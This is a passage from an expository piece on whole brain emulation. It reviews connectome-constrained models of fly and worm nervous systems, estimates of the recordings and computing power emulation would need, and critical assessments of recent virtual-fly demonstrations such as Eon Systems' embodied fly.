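Wiring proved much more useful in the fly's visual system. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled the circuits that detect movement, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They assumed that all cells of one type have the same time constant and resting voltage, and that a connection's strength is proportional to its number of synapses, with one scale factor for each pair of connected types. This left 734 unknown numbers, compared with well over a million if they had estimated every connection separately.

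They found those numbers by showing the model film clips and adjusting it until a small additional network could work out from the model's activity how things in the clips were moving. They did not use recordings of neural activity for this. They repeated the process to produce 50 models with the same wiring but different settings, and compared the models' neurons with the results of 26 earlier experiments.

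Experimenters had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light or to darkness. The median prediction across the models was correct for all 32, and the model best at detecting motion got 30 right. The models also correctly predicted that T4 and T5 neurons respond to moving edges, and that the neurons feeding into them do not respond more strongly to any one direction of motion.

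Both the wiring and the training were necessary. Models with the real wiring and random settings predicted light and dark preferences well but direction badly. Trained models built only from which cell types connect, not from the connections between individual neurons, also did badly.

Even so, the 50 models disagreed about some cells. One subtype of T4 prefers upward motion in real flies. Some models got this right, others had it preferring downward motion, and a third group gave it no preference. The average error on the film clips was 5.297 for the models with the correct preference and 5.316 for those with the opposite one, a difference of less than half a per cent. So models with opposite internal workings can be almost equally good at the task. A single recording would help a lot here, because selecting the models that get T4 right also selects those that get two of its input cell types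 right.

The model falls well short of an emulation of one fly's visual system. Lappalainen and colleagues pieced its wiring together from separate partial maps, repeated the same pattern across 721 columns, and left out gap junctions and neuromodulators. To choose a training task, they also had to know that the circuit detects motion. Nobody could specify the right task for most of the human cortex. This is a version of Byrnes's complaint about copying circuits without knowing what they are for.

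Wiring may sometimes reveal what cells do. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) inferred from connections alone that six types of cell in the fly's visual system respond to the orientation of what the fly sees, helping it recognise shapes. He presents this as a prediction for experimenters to test.

### How few recordings would be enough?

If a connectome leaves several possibilities open, recordings from some of the neurons might decide between them. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied how many would be needed. They used an artificial network, the "teacher", to stand for a brain, and trained a second network, the "student", to imitate it. In simplified form, each neuron's activity $r_i$ in such a network follows

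$$r_i = \phi\Big(g_i \sum_j J_{ij}\, r_j + b_i\Big)$$

where $J_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$, $g_i$ is how strongly neuron $i$ responds to its input, $b_i$ is its baseline, and $\phi$ is a fixed curve relating input to activity. The student knew every $J_{ij}$ but none of the values of $g_i$ or $b_i$. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar trained it to match the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons and then checked its predictions for the rest.

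The student predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance, while students without the connectome failed. The number of recordings needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, roughly how many independent patterns it combines, and not on the number of neurons. The study included two fly circuits, one that controls a larva's movements and one in the brain that tracks which way a fly is facing. The direction-tracking cells, for example, can represent only one direction at a time, so recording a few of them shows fairly well what the others are doing. The theory also indicates which neurons are most worth recording.

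This would be very good news for emulation if it applied to real brains, because nobody can record most of a mammal's neurons. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, a fuller account of the same theory, finds that without recordings, a connectome often isn't enough to determine a network's activity, even when the network performs a known task. The teachers were also artificial, so the student's equations had the right form from the start and didn't leave out neuropeptides or other mechanisms. Human activity over a lifetime of different situations may have a very high dimensionality, and copying a person would require much more than above-chance prediction.

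Lappalainen and colleagues also found that wiring helps more when connections are sparse. They built artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits, then tried to predict the activity of each network's neurons from its wiring and its task. When each neuron had only 10 per cent of the possible connections, the predicted and true activity had a typical correlation of 0.85. At 80 per cent, the correlation fell to 0.38. When the modellers also had rough estimates of connection strengths, it stayed above 0.9 throughout. Brains are far sparser than any of these networks, which is encouraging. Because even rough estimates helped so much, there is strong reason to look for signs of synaptic strength in a scan.

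Some features of a brain's activity may not depend on its exact wiring. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports that the number and weight of connections governed the overall response of a model of a fly larva's brain. The exact wiring governed how inputs travelled through the model and how activity was patterned in the mushroom body, a centre for learning. A model with the wrong wiring could therefore pass a test that measured only overall activity.

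### Benchmarks and artificial brain tissue

Researchers have begun to compare models on standard tests. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the first benchmarks in which a program must predict neurons' future activity from the connectome and recordings of past activity. Shared tests make it harder for modellers to choose comparisons that favour their own models.

However, a program can forecast activity from statistical patterns without reproducing the mechanism behind them, so a simulation might score highly without being an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests that also cover behaviour and responses to deliberate interference. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* tested whether models could predict the effect of one such interference, using light to control neurons in mice. Some added biological features, such as spiking cells and separate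 excitatory and inhibitory neurons, improved the predictions.

*The Brain Emulation Challenge*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, uses artificial tissue instead of living brains. Software grows the tissue with known wiring and a known function. Entrants receive data like those from a real scan or recording and try to reconstruct the working circuit. The organisers can score how closely each entry matches the original's structure, activity and behaviour, which nobody can do fully with a real brain. The circuits become more complicated with each level, so a failure at an early level should be fairly easy to diagnose.

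This seems a sensible way to find out which reconstruction methods don't work. It is less informative when a method passes the test, because the tissue contains only the mechanisms its designers thought to include. A method that ignored neuropeptides could score perfectly on tissue that has none and still fail on a worm.

### How much living activity can be recorded?

Zanichelli and colleagues found no animal in which researchers have recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons at once, precisely enough to see single spikes.

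| Animal | Neurons | Largest recordings of individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | About 300 | About half of the nervous system |
| Young zebrafish | Roughly 100,000 | About 80 per cent of the brain |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Tens of thousands |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 1 million, all in the cortex |
| Human | About 86 billion | Very small samples, in clinical settings |

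Most large recordings use calcium imaging, in which a protein glows when calcium enters an active cell. The microscopes typically take between one and 30 pictures of the whole volume each second, while a spike lasts about a thousandth of a second, so the recordings often blur several spikes together. Electrodes can time each spike precisely, but they usually reach only a few hundred to a few thousand cells. Voltage imaging, which uses proteins that respond directly to a cell's voltage, may eventually provide precise timing across many cells. It has recorded tens of thousands of neurons in young zebrafish, though only for short periods.

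Most recordings last minutes or hours, and the animal usually has to keep its head still, so they are a poor guide to sleep, free movement or learning over several days. They also capture very little of the brain's chemistry, because sensors exist for only a small fraction of its hundreds of signalling molecules.

Stimulating every neuron would settle many of the ambiguities, but it becomes impractical in larger brains. At the worm experiment's pace of one neuron every 30 seconds, stimulating each neuron once would take about seven weeks in a fly's brain and about 80,000 years in a human brain. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* proposes using the connectome to choose which neurons to stimulate when mapping how strongly each neuron influences the others (the "effectome"). It suggests that small, largely independent groups of neurons produce the fly's brain activity. If experiments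 confirm this, researchers could study the most important groups without testing every cell.

### Learning the rules in small animals

Fixed tissue can be imaged for years, while a recording has to finish during an animal's life and without damaging its brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect mapping to move further ahead of recording in large brains. This makes their plan to learn structure-to-function rules in small animals more important.

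Let $a_i$ be everything a scan shows about a neuron or synapse, such as its shape, size and labelled proteins, and let $p_i$ be the numbers a model needs for it. The aim is to find a rule $M$ such that

$$p_i \approx M(a_i)$$

Researchers would record and stimulate the neurons of a worm, fly or young zebrafish, then scan the same animal's brain. They would learn $M$ from some of the neurons, then test it on neurons and animals they had set aside.

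The fly vision model gives some reason to think this could work, since having cells of the same type share the same numbers removed nearly all the unknowns. If the human brain has 3,000 types of neuron, there would be at most 9 million ordered pairs of types, compared with $10^{14}$ individual synapses. Estimating 9 million connection strengths is still a huge task, but machine learning routinely handles more parameters than that.

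The plan would fail if the scan left out something essential. Two neurons could look identical but have different mixtures of ion channels, so no rule based on appearance could give the right model parameters for both. Labelling more proteins would help, but researchers would have to know which ones to label. Using an average for each cell type might also be a poor substitute for measuring individual cells, since some of what distinguishes one person's brain from another's could be in the variation between cells of the same type.

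A rule might also work in a fish but fail in a person. Many neurons in the fly's early visual system don't produce spikes, and human neurons are much larger, with more branches. Learning rules are a particular worry, because a few hours of recordings contain little evidence about changes that take weeks.

Data are also scarce. Zanichelli and colleagues say that recordings and wiring from the same individual are exceptionally rare, and that the few existing maps of this kind often lack the molecular labels that $M$ would need. The largest mammalian example is a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* reports that researchers have matched nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons in that volume to recordings.

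Those mouse neurons could provide an early test. Researchers could learn a rule from fish and flies, apply it to the mouse's wiring, and compare the predicted activity with the recordings. The missing labels would make the test hard, and a failure might mean only that the rule needed more molecular information. But discovering this in a cubic millimetre of mouse brain would cost far less than discovering it after scanning a human brain.

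## How much detail and computing power would it take?

The computing power needed to run an em depends mainly on how much detail the brain model needs. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguished eleven levels of detail, adapting a scheme John Fiala proposed at the 2007 workshop. Their estimates below are for a human brain running at human speed. An "operation" is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication.

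| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Memory (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational modules | Mental functions, as in classic AI programs | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2. Brain regions | Connections among some 100,000 regions | Unknown | $3 \times 10^{7}$ |
| 3. Groups of neurons | The average activity of each group | $10^{15}$ | $5 \times 10^{13}$ |
| 4. Spiking neurons | Single neurons, their spikes and synapses | $10^{18}$ | $8 \times 10^{15}$ |
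| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each piece of a cell | $10^{22}$ | $10^{16}$ |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | $10^{25}$ | $10^{18}$ |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene activity | $10^{26}$ | $10^{19}$ |
| 8. Protein complexes | How proteins have joined together | $10^{27}$ | $10^{20}$ |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell they are | $10^{30}$ | $10^{21}$ |
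| 10. Single molecules | The position and motion of every molecule | $10^{43}$ | $3 \times 10^{26}$ |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions between and within molecules | Unknown | Unknown |

(Two entries don't match the roadmap's own inputs. Ten operations for each of $10^{15}$ connections, a thousand times a second, comes to $10^{19}$ at level 4. The inputs for level 5 give $10^{21}$.)

Modeling the brain at a lower, more detailed level takes more computing power but less theory. Physicists understand how atoms move, but nobody could write a model at level 1, the highest level, without knowing what each part of the mind does.

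In an informal poll, workshop participants roughly agreed that emulation would need levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about simpler models. Two others thought early emulations might need parts of levels 8 or 9 until researchers learned what they could leave out. Fiala argued that a model needs at least level 4 to capture an individual brain, and probably level 6 or lower to capture everything that ion channels and proteins contribute. These were the opinions of a small group in 2007, and Zanichelli and colleagues still treat the question as open.

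Some mechanisms don't fit neatly into the table. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, can excite or inhibit nearby neurons. Modelling them as finely as neurons would multiply the memory needed by ten or more, but would add much less computing because glia act over seconds. Neurons can also affect their neighbours through electric fields, and Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that tracking these fields would take only about 10 terabytes. They think an emulation is very unlikely to need quantum computation, because quantum states in warm tissue should break down about ten orders of magnitude faster than neurons signal.

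### Lasers and turbulence

A brain model can leave out finer levels of detail only if the brain's behavior at the modeled level can be predicted without them. Sandberg and Bostrom call this condition scale separation. Lasers meet it. Their light comes from countless atoms interacting with an electromagnetic field, but physicists can accurately predict how the patterns of light grow and fade without tracking individual atoms. Turbulent water does not, because small swirls keep affecting large ones. Hanson argues that brains decouple their signals from other physical activity, which amounts to saying that brains also have scale separation.

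If brains were instead like turbulent water, two brains in exactly the same level 5 state could still do different things next because their proteins differed. No level 5 rule could predict both correctly. The modeller would have to move down to level 6, where the same problem would appear, and so on down to single molecules at level 10. Emulation at that level would take about $6 \times 10^{24}$ machines like El Capitan, an American supercomputer from 2024 that performs $1.74 \times 10^{18}$ operations a second. This is why Sandberg and Bostrom say that a lack of scale separation would make emulation infeasible.

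Experimenters have influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating a single neuron. This is a reason to doubt that level 3 is enough, since it records only the average activity of a group of neurons, but it is compatible with level 4, which includes individual neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom think finer detail might stop mattering at the synapse, if a simple rule can replace its chemistry, or at the scale where concentrations can stand in for individual molecules. Researchers can look for this point by modelling the same small circuit at two levels and checking whether the coarser model behaves differently.

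### Chaos and noise

More detail would do little to overcome chaos, because a small error $\delta_0$ in the starting state grows roughly as

$$\delta(t) = \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

where $\lambda$ measures how fast nearby histories separate. Suppose, purely for illustration, that errors in a brain model double every 10 milliseconds. A scan a thousand times more accurate would keep the model on track for only another 100 milliseconds, since ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand.

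The roadmap's looser standard avoids this problem because it requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Zanichelli and colleagues describe this noise level as the variation between repeated trials, which laboratories can measure in animals.

Noise also limits how precisely a computer has to store its numbers. Electrical recordings from brain tissue have background noise of tens of microvolts. A neuron's voltage varies over roughly 100 millivolts, and a 16-bit number can divide that range into 65,536 steps of about 1.5 microvolts each. These steps are smaller than the noise, so the brain's continuous voltages don't prevent a digital copy.

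The noise standard needs an amendment for faulty rules, because their errors don't average out over time as random ones do. If a synapse's effect varies randomly by 10 per cent from one spike to the next, its average over 10,000 spikes will typically be within 0.1 per cent of the true value. But a model that makes the synapse 1 per cent too strong will still be 1 per cent wrong after 10,000 spikes. That error is well below the noise in any one spike, yet it could affect everything the brain learns from the synapse. Modellers should therefore compare the model with the brain on long-run averages as well as at single moments.

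### How complicated is one neuron?

Simple level 4 models treat a neuron as a single point, which is safe only if its branches do little processing of their own. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) tested this on a detailed computer model of one large neuron from a rat's cortex. They trained artificial neural networks to predict, to the millisecond, when the neuron would fire in response to its synaptic inputs. A close match required a network with five to eight layers. When they removed NMDA receptors from the model, which help a branch respond strongly to several inputs at once, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

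This result suggests that branches matter, but not that an emulation must run a deep network for every neuron. The network's depth shows how hard the cell is to imitate with one general-purpose kind of network. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler and colleagues (2023) matched the same modelled cell with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, instead of the deep network's millions, by using a model with slowly fading memory variables, which suit a neuron better.

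If each of those 10,000 numbers took two operations every millisecond, 86 billion such neurons would need about $1.7 \times 10^{18}$ operations a second, roughly the speed of the supercomputer El Capitan. The deep network would need hundreds of times more. But both studies imitated a computer model of a neuron, so they can't show the effects of anything the model left out.

Compartmental models are another way to represent branches. Zanichelli and colleagues say that two to five compartments are thought to be enough in many situations, although some detailed models use thousands.

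### Operations per second

The computing power needed to simulate the cells alone is easy to estimate. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron takes 4,000 to 40,000 operations per second. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) cites the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich's figure of about 1.2 million operations per second for a Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, which models ion channels explicitly.

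| Cell model | Operations per second, one neuron | Operations per second, 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4,000–40,000 | $3 \times 10^{14}$ to $3 \times 10^{15}$ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 1.2 million | $10^{17}$ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, five compartments | 6 million | $5 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 10,000 compartments | 12 billion | $10^{21}$ |

The last three rows are all level 5 models, so knowing the level still leaves the required computing power uncertain by a factor of 10,000. The roadmap's figure for level 5 is so high because it assumes 10,000 compartments per neuron.

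Simulating synapses can take more computation than simulating cells. A program that updates $10^{14}$ synapses every tenth of a millisecond, at ten operations each, needs $10^{19}$ operations a second. But most synapses are idle most of the time, since human neurons typically fire between 0.5 and 4 times a second at rest. An "event-driven" program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. At an average of one spike a second, it would need only $10^{15}$ operations a second for the same synapses. This advantage shrinks when many neurons fire at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that software support for this method is still rare.

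If a handful of compartments per neuron is enough, a reasonable working range for emulating a human brain at human speed is $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ operations a second. Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) gives a lower range of $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$, with $10^{15}$ more likely than not to be enough. But that range is for performing the brain's tasks with the right software. An emulation has to reproduce how the brain performs them, which may be much less efficient on a computer.

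Estimates based on mouse neurons could be too high or too low for humans. Human neurons are larger and have more branches, so they may need more compartments. However, in one comparison, neurons in macaque cortex received two to five times fewer synapses than those in mouse cortex. About 80 per cent of human neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny cells with only a few inputs, which should take little computing power to model.

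Memory is easier to estimate. Each synapse needs about 17 bytes, with 5 to identify the cell at its other end and 12 for three 4-byte variables that describe the synapse's current effect and short-term changes. For $10^{14}$ synapses, that comes to 1.7 petabytes. Modeling each cell as five compartments would add only about 7 terabytes. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, so the model would fit.

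Some memory estimates are much larger, and at least one is a mistake. Zanichelli and colleagues repeat an upper estimate of $1.12 \times 10^{28}$ bits from the roadmap's appendix. But the appendix's assumptions of $10^{11}$ neurons, 10,000 compartments per neuron, and 14 bytes per compartment give $1.12 \times 10^{17}$ bits, or 14 petabytes, so the printed figure is 100 billion times too large.

Hanson's typical em runs at 1,000 times human speed, which multiplies the operations needed per second by 1,000. Even at the bottom of the working range, one such em would need $10^{20}$ operations a second, as many as nearly 60 El Capitan supercomputers can perform. Zanichelli and colleagues give $600 million as a typical cost for a supercomputer like this, so the hardware for one worker would cost about $35 billion. Computing would have to become many thousands of times cheaper for Hanson's economy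 to be possible.

A fast em needs no more memory than a slow one, but its computer has to be more compact. The quickest signals cross a human brain in about a millisecond. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so a computer running an em at human speed could be up to about 300 kilometres across. At 1,000 times human speed, the limit is about 300 metres, roughly the size of a large data centre.

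### The largest runs so far

In 2005, Izhikevich simulated a network with $10^{11}$ neurons and $10^{15}$ synapses on 27 processors. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days. His computers couldn't store that many synapses, so the program generated each one from a formula when needed and then discarded it. An emulation can't do this, because a person's synapses hold her memories and no formula would reproduce them.

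Lu and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, have run a model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on about 14,000 graphics chips. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it ran 65 to 119 times slower than a real brain. The cells were leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and the wiring came from brain scans divided into 3-millimetre cubes, with connections between cells assigned by probability. After the researchers fitted the model to a volunteer's scans, its activity correlated at 0.75 with the measured activity across the cortex. This is a weak test of whether the model copies a brain, because such scans average over huge numbers of neurons and the fitting used the same kind of data.

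A Japanese team modelled a human-sized cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses, on the K supercomputer, where it ran 578 times slower than real time. The model reproduced a reflex that moves the eyes to follow a moving scene. This is a better test than matching a brain scan because it involves a known function. The model's wiring was generated statistically rather than copied from a person's brain.

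In 2025, researchers at Germany's Jülich Research Centre showed that a network of simple spiking cells could be scaled up on the JUPITER supercomputer to about 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the size of the human cerebral cortex. The same year, a team from Tokyo's University of Electro-Communications and Seattle's Allen Institute announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, run on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. It had nearly 10 million neurons, each divided into compartments, and 26 billion synapses. Neither model copied an individual's brain, because nobody has mapped a whole mouse or human cortex.

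These runs show that computers can simulate as many neurons as a human brain has. Matching the number of synapses is harder. The Fudan model had fewer than a third as many as the human neocortex alone, which has an estimated 164 trillion. The chips it ran on had 16 gigabytes of memory each, or about 224 terabytes in all, which is less than 5 bytes for each of the model's synapses. The machine therefore could not have held all of a human brain's synapses in the form described above.

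Memory has become the bottleneck because processors have improved much faster. Zanichelli and colleagues report that El Capitan is about 42,400 times faster than Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 but has only 540 times as much memory. Data transfer has lagged too. Every two years, peak processing speed has tripled, while the rate at which chips can fetch data from memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of connections between chips by 1.4. Over twenty years, those rates multiply processing speed by 59,000, memory access speed by 110 and connection speed by 29.

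Moving data slows brain models more than many other programs because they do little arithmetic on each number they fetch. A program that updates every synapse every tenth of a millisecond has to read most of its 1.7 petabytes of data 10,000 times for each second of the em's life. A single spike may also have to reach thousands of cells on different chips.

Neuromorphic computers, whose chips imitate the layout of neurons, reduce the traffic by keeping memory close to the processors and working only when spikes arrive. The largest that Zanichelli and colleagues mention, Intel's Hala Point, can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these machines would hold a human brain's neurons, but holding its $10^{14}$ synapses would take nearly 800. The Allen Institute suggests in *How far are we from human brain simulation and what will it mean for science?* (2026) that a human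 emulation would need something like an entire data centre to itself.

### Were the 2008 dates right?

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated when enough hardware for each level of detail would cost $1 million. They made two forecasts for processing, one based on supercomputers and the other on ordinary computers.

| Level | Processing, supercomputer trend | Processing, ordinary computers | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
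| 4 | 2019 | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5 | 2033 | 2068 | 2019 |
| 6 | 2044 | 2087 | 2029 |

The supercomputer dates make more sense as dates for the world's fastest computer. They can't really be for a $1 million machine, because they start from Roadrunner, which reached $10^{15}$ operations a second in 2008 and cost about $100 million. If they are for the fastest computer, the forecast for level 4 was close. The American supercomputer Frontier passed $10^{18}$ operations a second in 2022, three years later than forecast.

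Supercomputers have still improved more slowly than the roadmap assumed. Speed rose about 1,700-fold in the 16 years from Roadrunner to El Capitan, or tenfold every five years, while the roadmap expected tenfold every 3.7 years. At the slower pace, the fastest machine would reach the level 5 figure in about 2043 and the level 6 figure in the late 2050s.

The forecast for ordinary computers looks safer because of chips built for AI. Zanichelli and colleagues put the theoretical speed of xAI's 100,000-chip cluster at more than $10^{20}$ operations a second, using 16-bit numbers. A thousand of those chips could therefore reach $10^{18}$. They would cost tens of millions of dollars, at tens of thousands each, so prices need to fall by a factor of perhaps 30 to meet the 2042 date.

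The forecast that $1 million would buy 8 petabytes of working memory by 2019 was much too optimistic. Five years later, El Capitan, a supercomputer in a class that typically costs $600 million, had only 5.4 petabytes. Its memory is fast and expensive, but a brain model that has to fetch its synapse data thousands of times a second can't easily use anything slower.

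## What has been emulated so far?

Models of small animals are limited mainly by a lack of measurements, not by computing power. Zanichelli and colleagues say that an ordinary computer can run a model of the worm and that a single graphics chip can run one of an insect's whole nervous system. Because measurements are missing, every model combines data from the animal with numbers that someone chose by hand or fitted by computer. Videos of virtual animals are hard to interpret because impressive behaviour can come from either the data or these numbers.

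### The worm

Researchers have had a wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has yet emulated the worm. In an essay for the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report (2025), Schons writes that sceptics usually complain, "Still no convincing digital worm", and so doubt that anything bigger could work.

Modellers needed much more than the wiring. Most of the worm's neurons use graded voltages instead of spikes, so modellers have to know how each cell's voltage responds to its inputs. To measure this directly, experimenters have to hold the worm still and cut through its outer layer, and they can record only one or a few cells at a time. Researchers could not switch worm neurons on with light until 2005, and tracking individual neurons in a constantly bending body was difficult for years afterwards. The 1986 map also combined three adult hermaphrodites, a larva and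 a male. Up to half of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age, so the map may not describe any one worm closely.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, took the wiring for its virtual worm from that map. Recordings existed for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the project inferred the properties of the rest from related channels in other species. The virtual worm can crawl, but it can't yet learn or find food by smell. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the nervous system sends signals to the body but receives none back.

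BAAIWorm, from 2024, closes that loop. It has 136 neurons, each divided into pieces less than two thousandths of a millimetre long, and a body with 96 muscles. Its makers checked five of the model neurons against recordings of real ones and assigned properties to the others by functional group. They then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from living worms, without requiring each synapse to have the sign that its neurotransmitter implies. The virtual worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical much as a real one does. Removing its synapses or gap junctions impairs this movement, so the network does contribute to it. But the crab circuit showed that very different settings can produce the same activity, so BAAIWorm's settings could easily be wrong. The model also has fewer than half of the worm's neurons and reproduces only one behaviour.

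Other researchers have given up on modeling the mechanism and instead trained artificial neural networks to predict the worm's neural activity. Networks trained on recordings from 284 worms make accurate predictions for up to about 20 seconds. Extending that to two minutes would take recordings from an estimated 8,400 worms, and the result would still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

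Modellers have done better with the fly, although its brain is much larger. An early attempt, *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain*, simulated 20,089 neurons, using connections predicted from images of individual neurons. It simulated only a resting brain.

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) used a real connectome to model 127,400 neurons as identical leaky integrate-and-fire cells. They set the strength of each connection from its synapse count, and its sign from the transmitter that software predicted from the microscope images. They didn't train the model on anything. They took the threshold, leak and delays from earlier studies of flies, which left the effect of a single synapse as the only free parameter. They chose its value so that firing the sugar-sensing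 neurons at 100 spikes a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. With the sugar neurons firing at 100 spikes a second, MN9 fired in every run of the model. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, it fired in only one run out of 100. This control shows that a brain-sized network with the wrong strengths would not have produced the same response.

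The researchers then compared the model with real flies. Earlier experiments had identified ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and make a fly extend its proboscis. All ten responded to sugar in the model, and eight could drive MN9. The model was less good at identifying the neurons that feeding depends on, finding three of the five known from experiments.

The best evidence comes from predictions that nobody had tested before. In the model, a group of taste neurons called Ir94e suppressed feeding, although biologists had suggested that these neurons attract flies to weak salt. When the researchers switched them on with light in living flies, the flies extended their proboscis less often in response to weak sugar. The model also correctly predicted that strong bitter signals would block the response to strong sugar and that Ir94e signals would not.

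The model also did well on grooming, although its one free parameter had been set using the feeding circuit. Two groups of touch neurons in the antenna connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, one group with 103 synapses and the other with 78. In the model, only the group with 103 synapses activated this neuron, and recordings from flies showed the same result. The other group has enough direct synapses that one would expect it to activate the neuron too, but it also excites inhibitory neurons, which apparently prevented this in the model.

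### Was it 91 or 95 per cent accurate?

Shiu and colleagues tested 164 predictions, and 91 per cent were correct. News reports often give 95 per cent instead. Eon Systems' announcement of its virtual fly, which Human Progress reposted as *The first multi behavior brain upload*, also says the model predicted "motor behavior" with 95 per cent accuracy.

The 95 per cent probably comes from one experiment within the 164. The researchers used light to activate 106 types of neuron, one type at a time, and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would move it, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent.

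This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because only 14 of the 106 types moved the proboscis. Answering "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent. A more informative result is that the model identified 10 of the 14 and wrongly flagged only one other type. On the predictions outside this experiment, it was 84 per cent accurate. None of these percentages measures how well the model reproduces a fly's movements, because the model had no body.

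In a real fly, a neuron called Phantom triggers feeding, perhaps by silencing another inhibitory neuron. The model failed to predict this because all its neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting one usually has no effect. It also failed on Usnea, a neuron that seems to rely on neuropeptides. Some of the model's successes depend on the assumption that glutamate inhibits neurons. If glutamate excites them instead, the predicted effects of bitter and Ir94e signals disappear. Shiu and colleagues also warn that the model's firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

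A fly brain's wiring, its neurotransmitters and one fitted parameter are enough to predict many of the fly's simple reflexes, at least roughly. Hanson's critics might have expected less from such crude model neurons. But each simulation lasted only one second, and nothing in the model could change with experience.

### Eon's embodied fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly. The fly follows invisible taste cues towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats. According to Futurism, Eon's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross called this the first embodied whole brain emulation to produce multiple behaviours, and "a copy of a biological brain".

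Eon Systems' technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The fly's brain is Shiu's 2024 model. Every 15 milliseconds, the program converts events in the virtual world into firing in chosen sensory neurons, runs the brain model, and reads a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Two types control turning, another sets forward speed, and others start grooming. Ready-made controllers turn these signals into leg movements. The fly eats when a neuron called MN9 fires.

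| Part of the demonstration | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Wiring of the brain | Measured in one female fly |
| Properties of the neurons | The same for every cell, with one fitted number |
| Vision | A separate trained model, with little effect on behaviour |
| How strongly taste and dust excite the sensory neurons | Set by hand |
| How strongly the brain's commands affect speed and turning | Set by hand |
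| Leg movements | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Learning, hunger and hormones | Largely missing |

Eon Systems compares this to driving a car, where you can predict much of what the car will do from the positions of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without simulating the engine. The comparison is fair, but it means the lifelike walking in the video is no evidence about the brain model. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons (the ones that carry commands to the body), and Eon uses only a handful. The eating isn't strong evidence either, because Shiu's team had chosen the model's one free parameter to make sugar activate MN9. The grooming is better evidence, although the 2024 paper had already demonstrated that circuit without a body.

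It is also hard for outsiders to check how much the brain contributes. When The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* appeared, Eon had released the code for the brain, which was based on the 2024 paper, but not the code that joined it to the body. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says that a random network connected to the body in this way might also produce a walking fly. The article says Eon used reinforcement learning to join the parts, whereas Eon describes controllers trained by imitation and connections set by hand. Shiu partly agreed with the criticism. He told The Transmitter that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that "digital twin" or "embodied model" might be a better name.

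Wissner-Gross argued that the step from a fly to a mouse is now a matter of scale, and The Decoder reported that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. But nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain. A mouse's behaviour also depends much more than a fly's on what it has learned, so a model without learning would leave out far more of it.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

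Two weeks after Eon's announcement, a team at the University of Washington released *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a virtual fly that walked using a simulated worm brain. The team modeled the worm's nervous system from its connectome, using synapse counts to set the strength of each connection and neurotransmitters to set its sign. They fed signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body into the worm's sensory neurons at random. Then they trained an artificial neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs, rewarding it when the legs moved like a real fly's.

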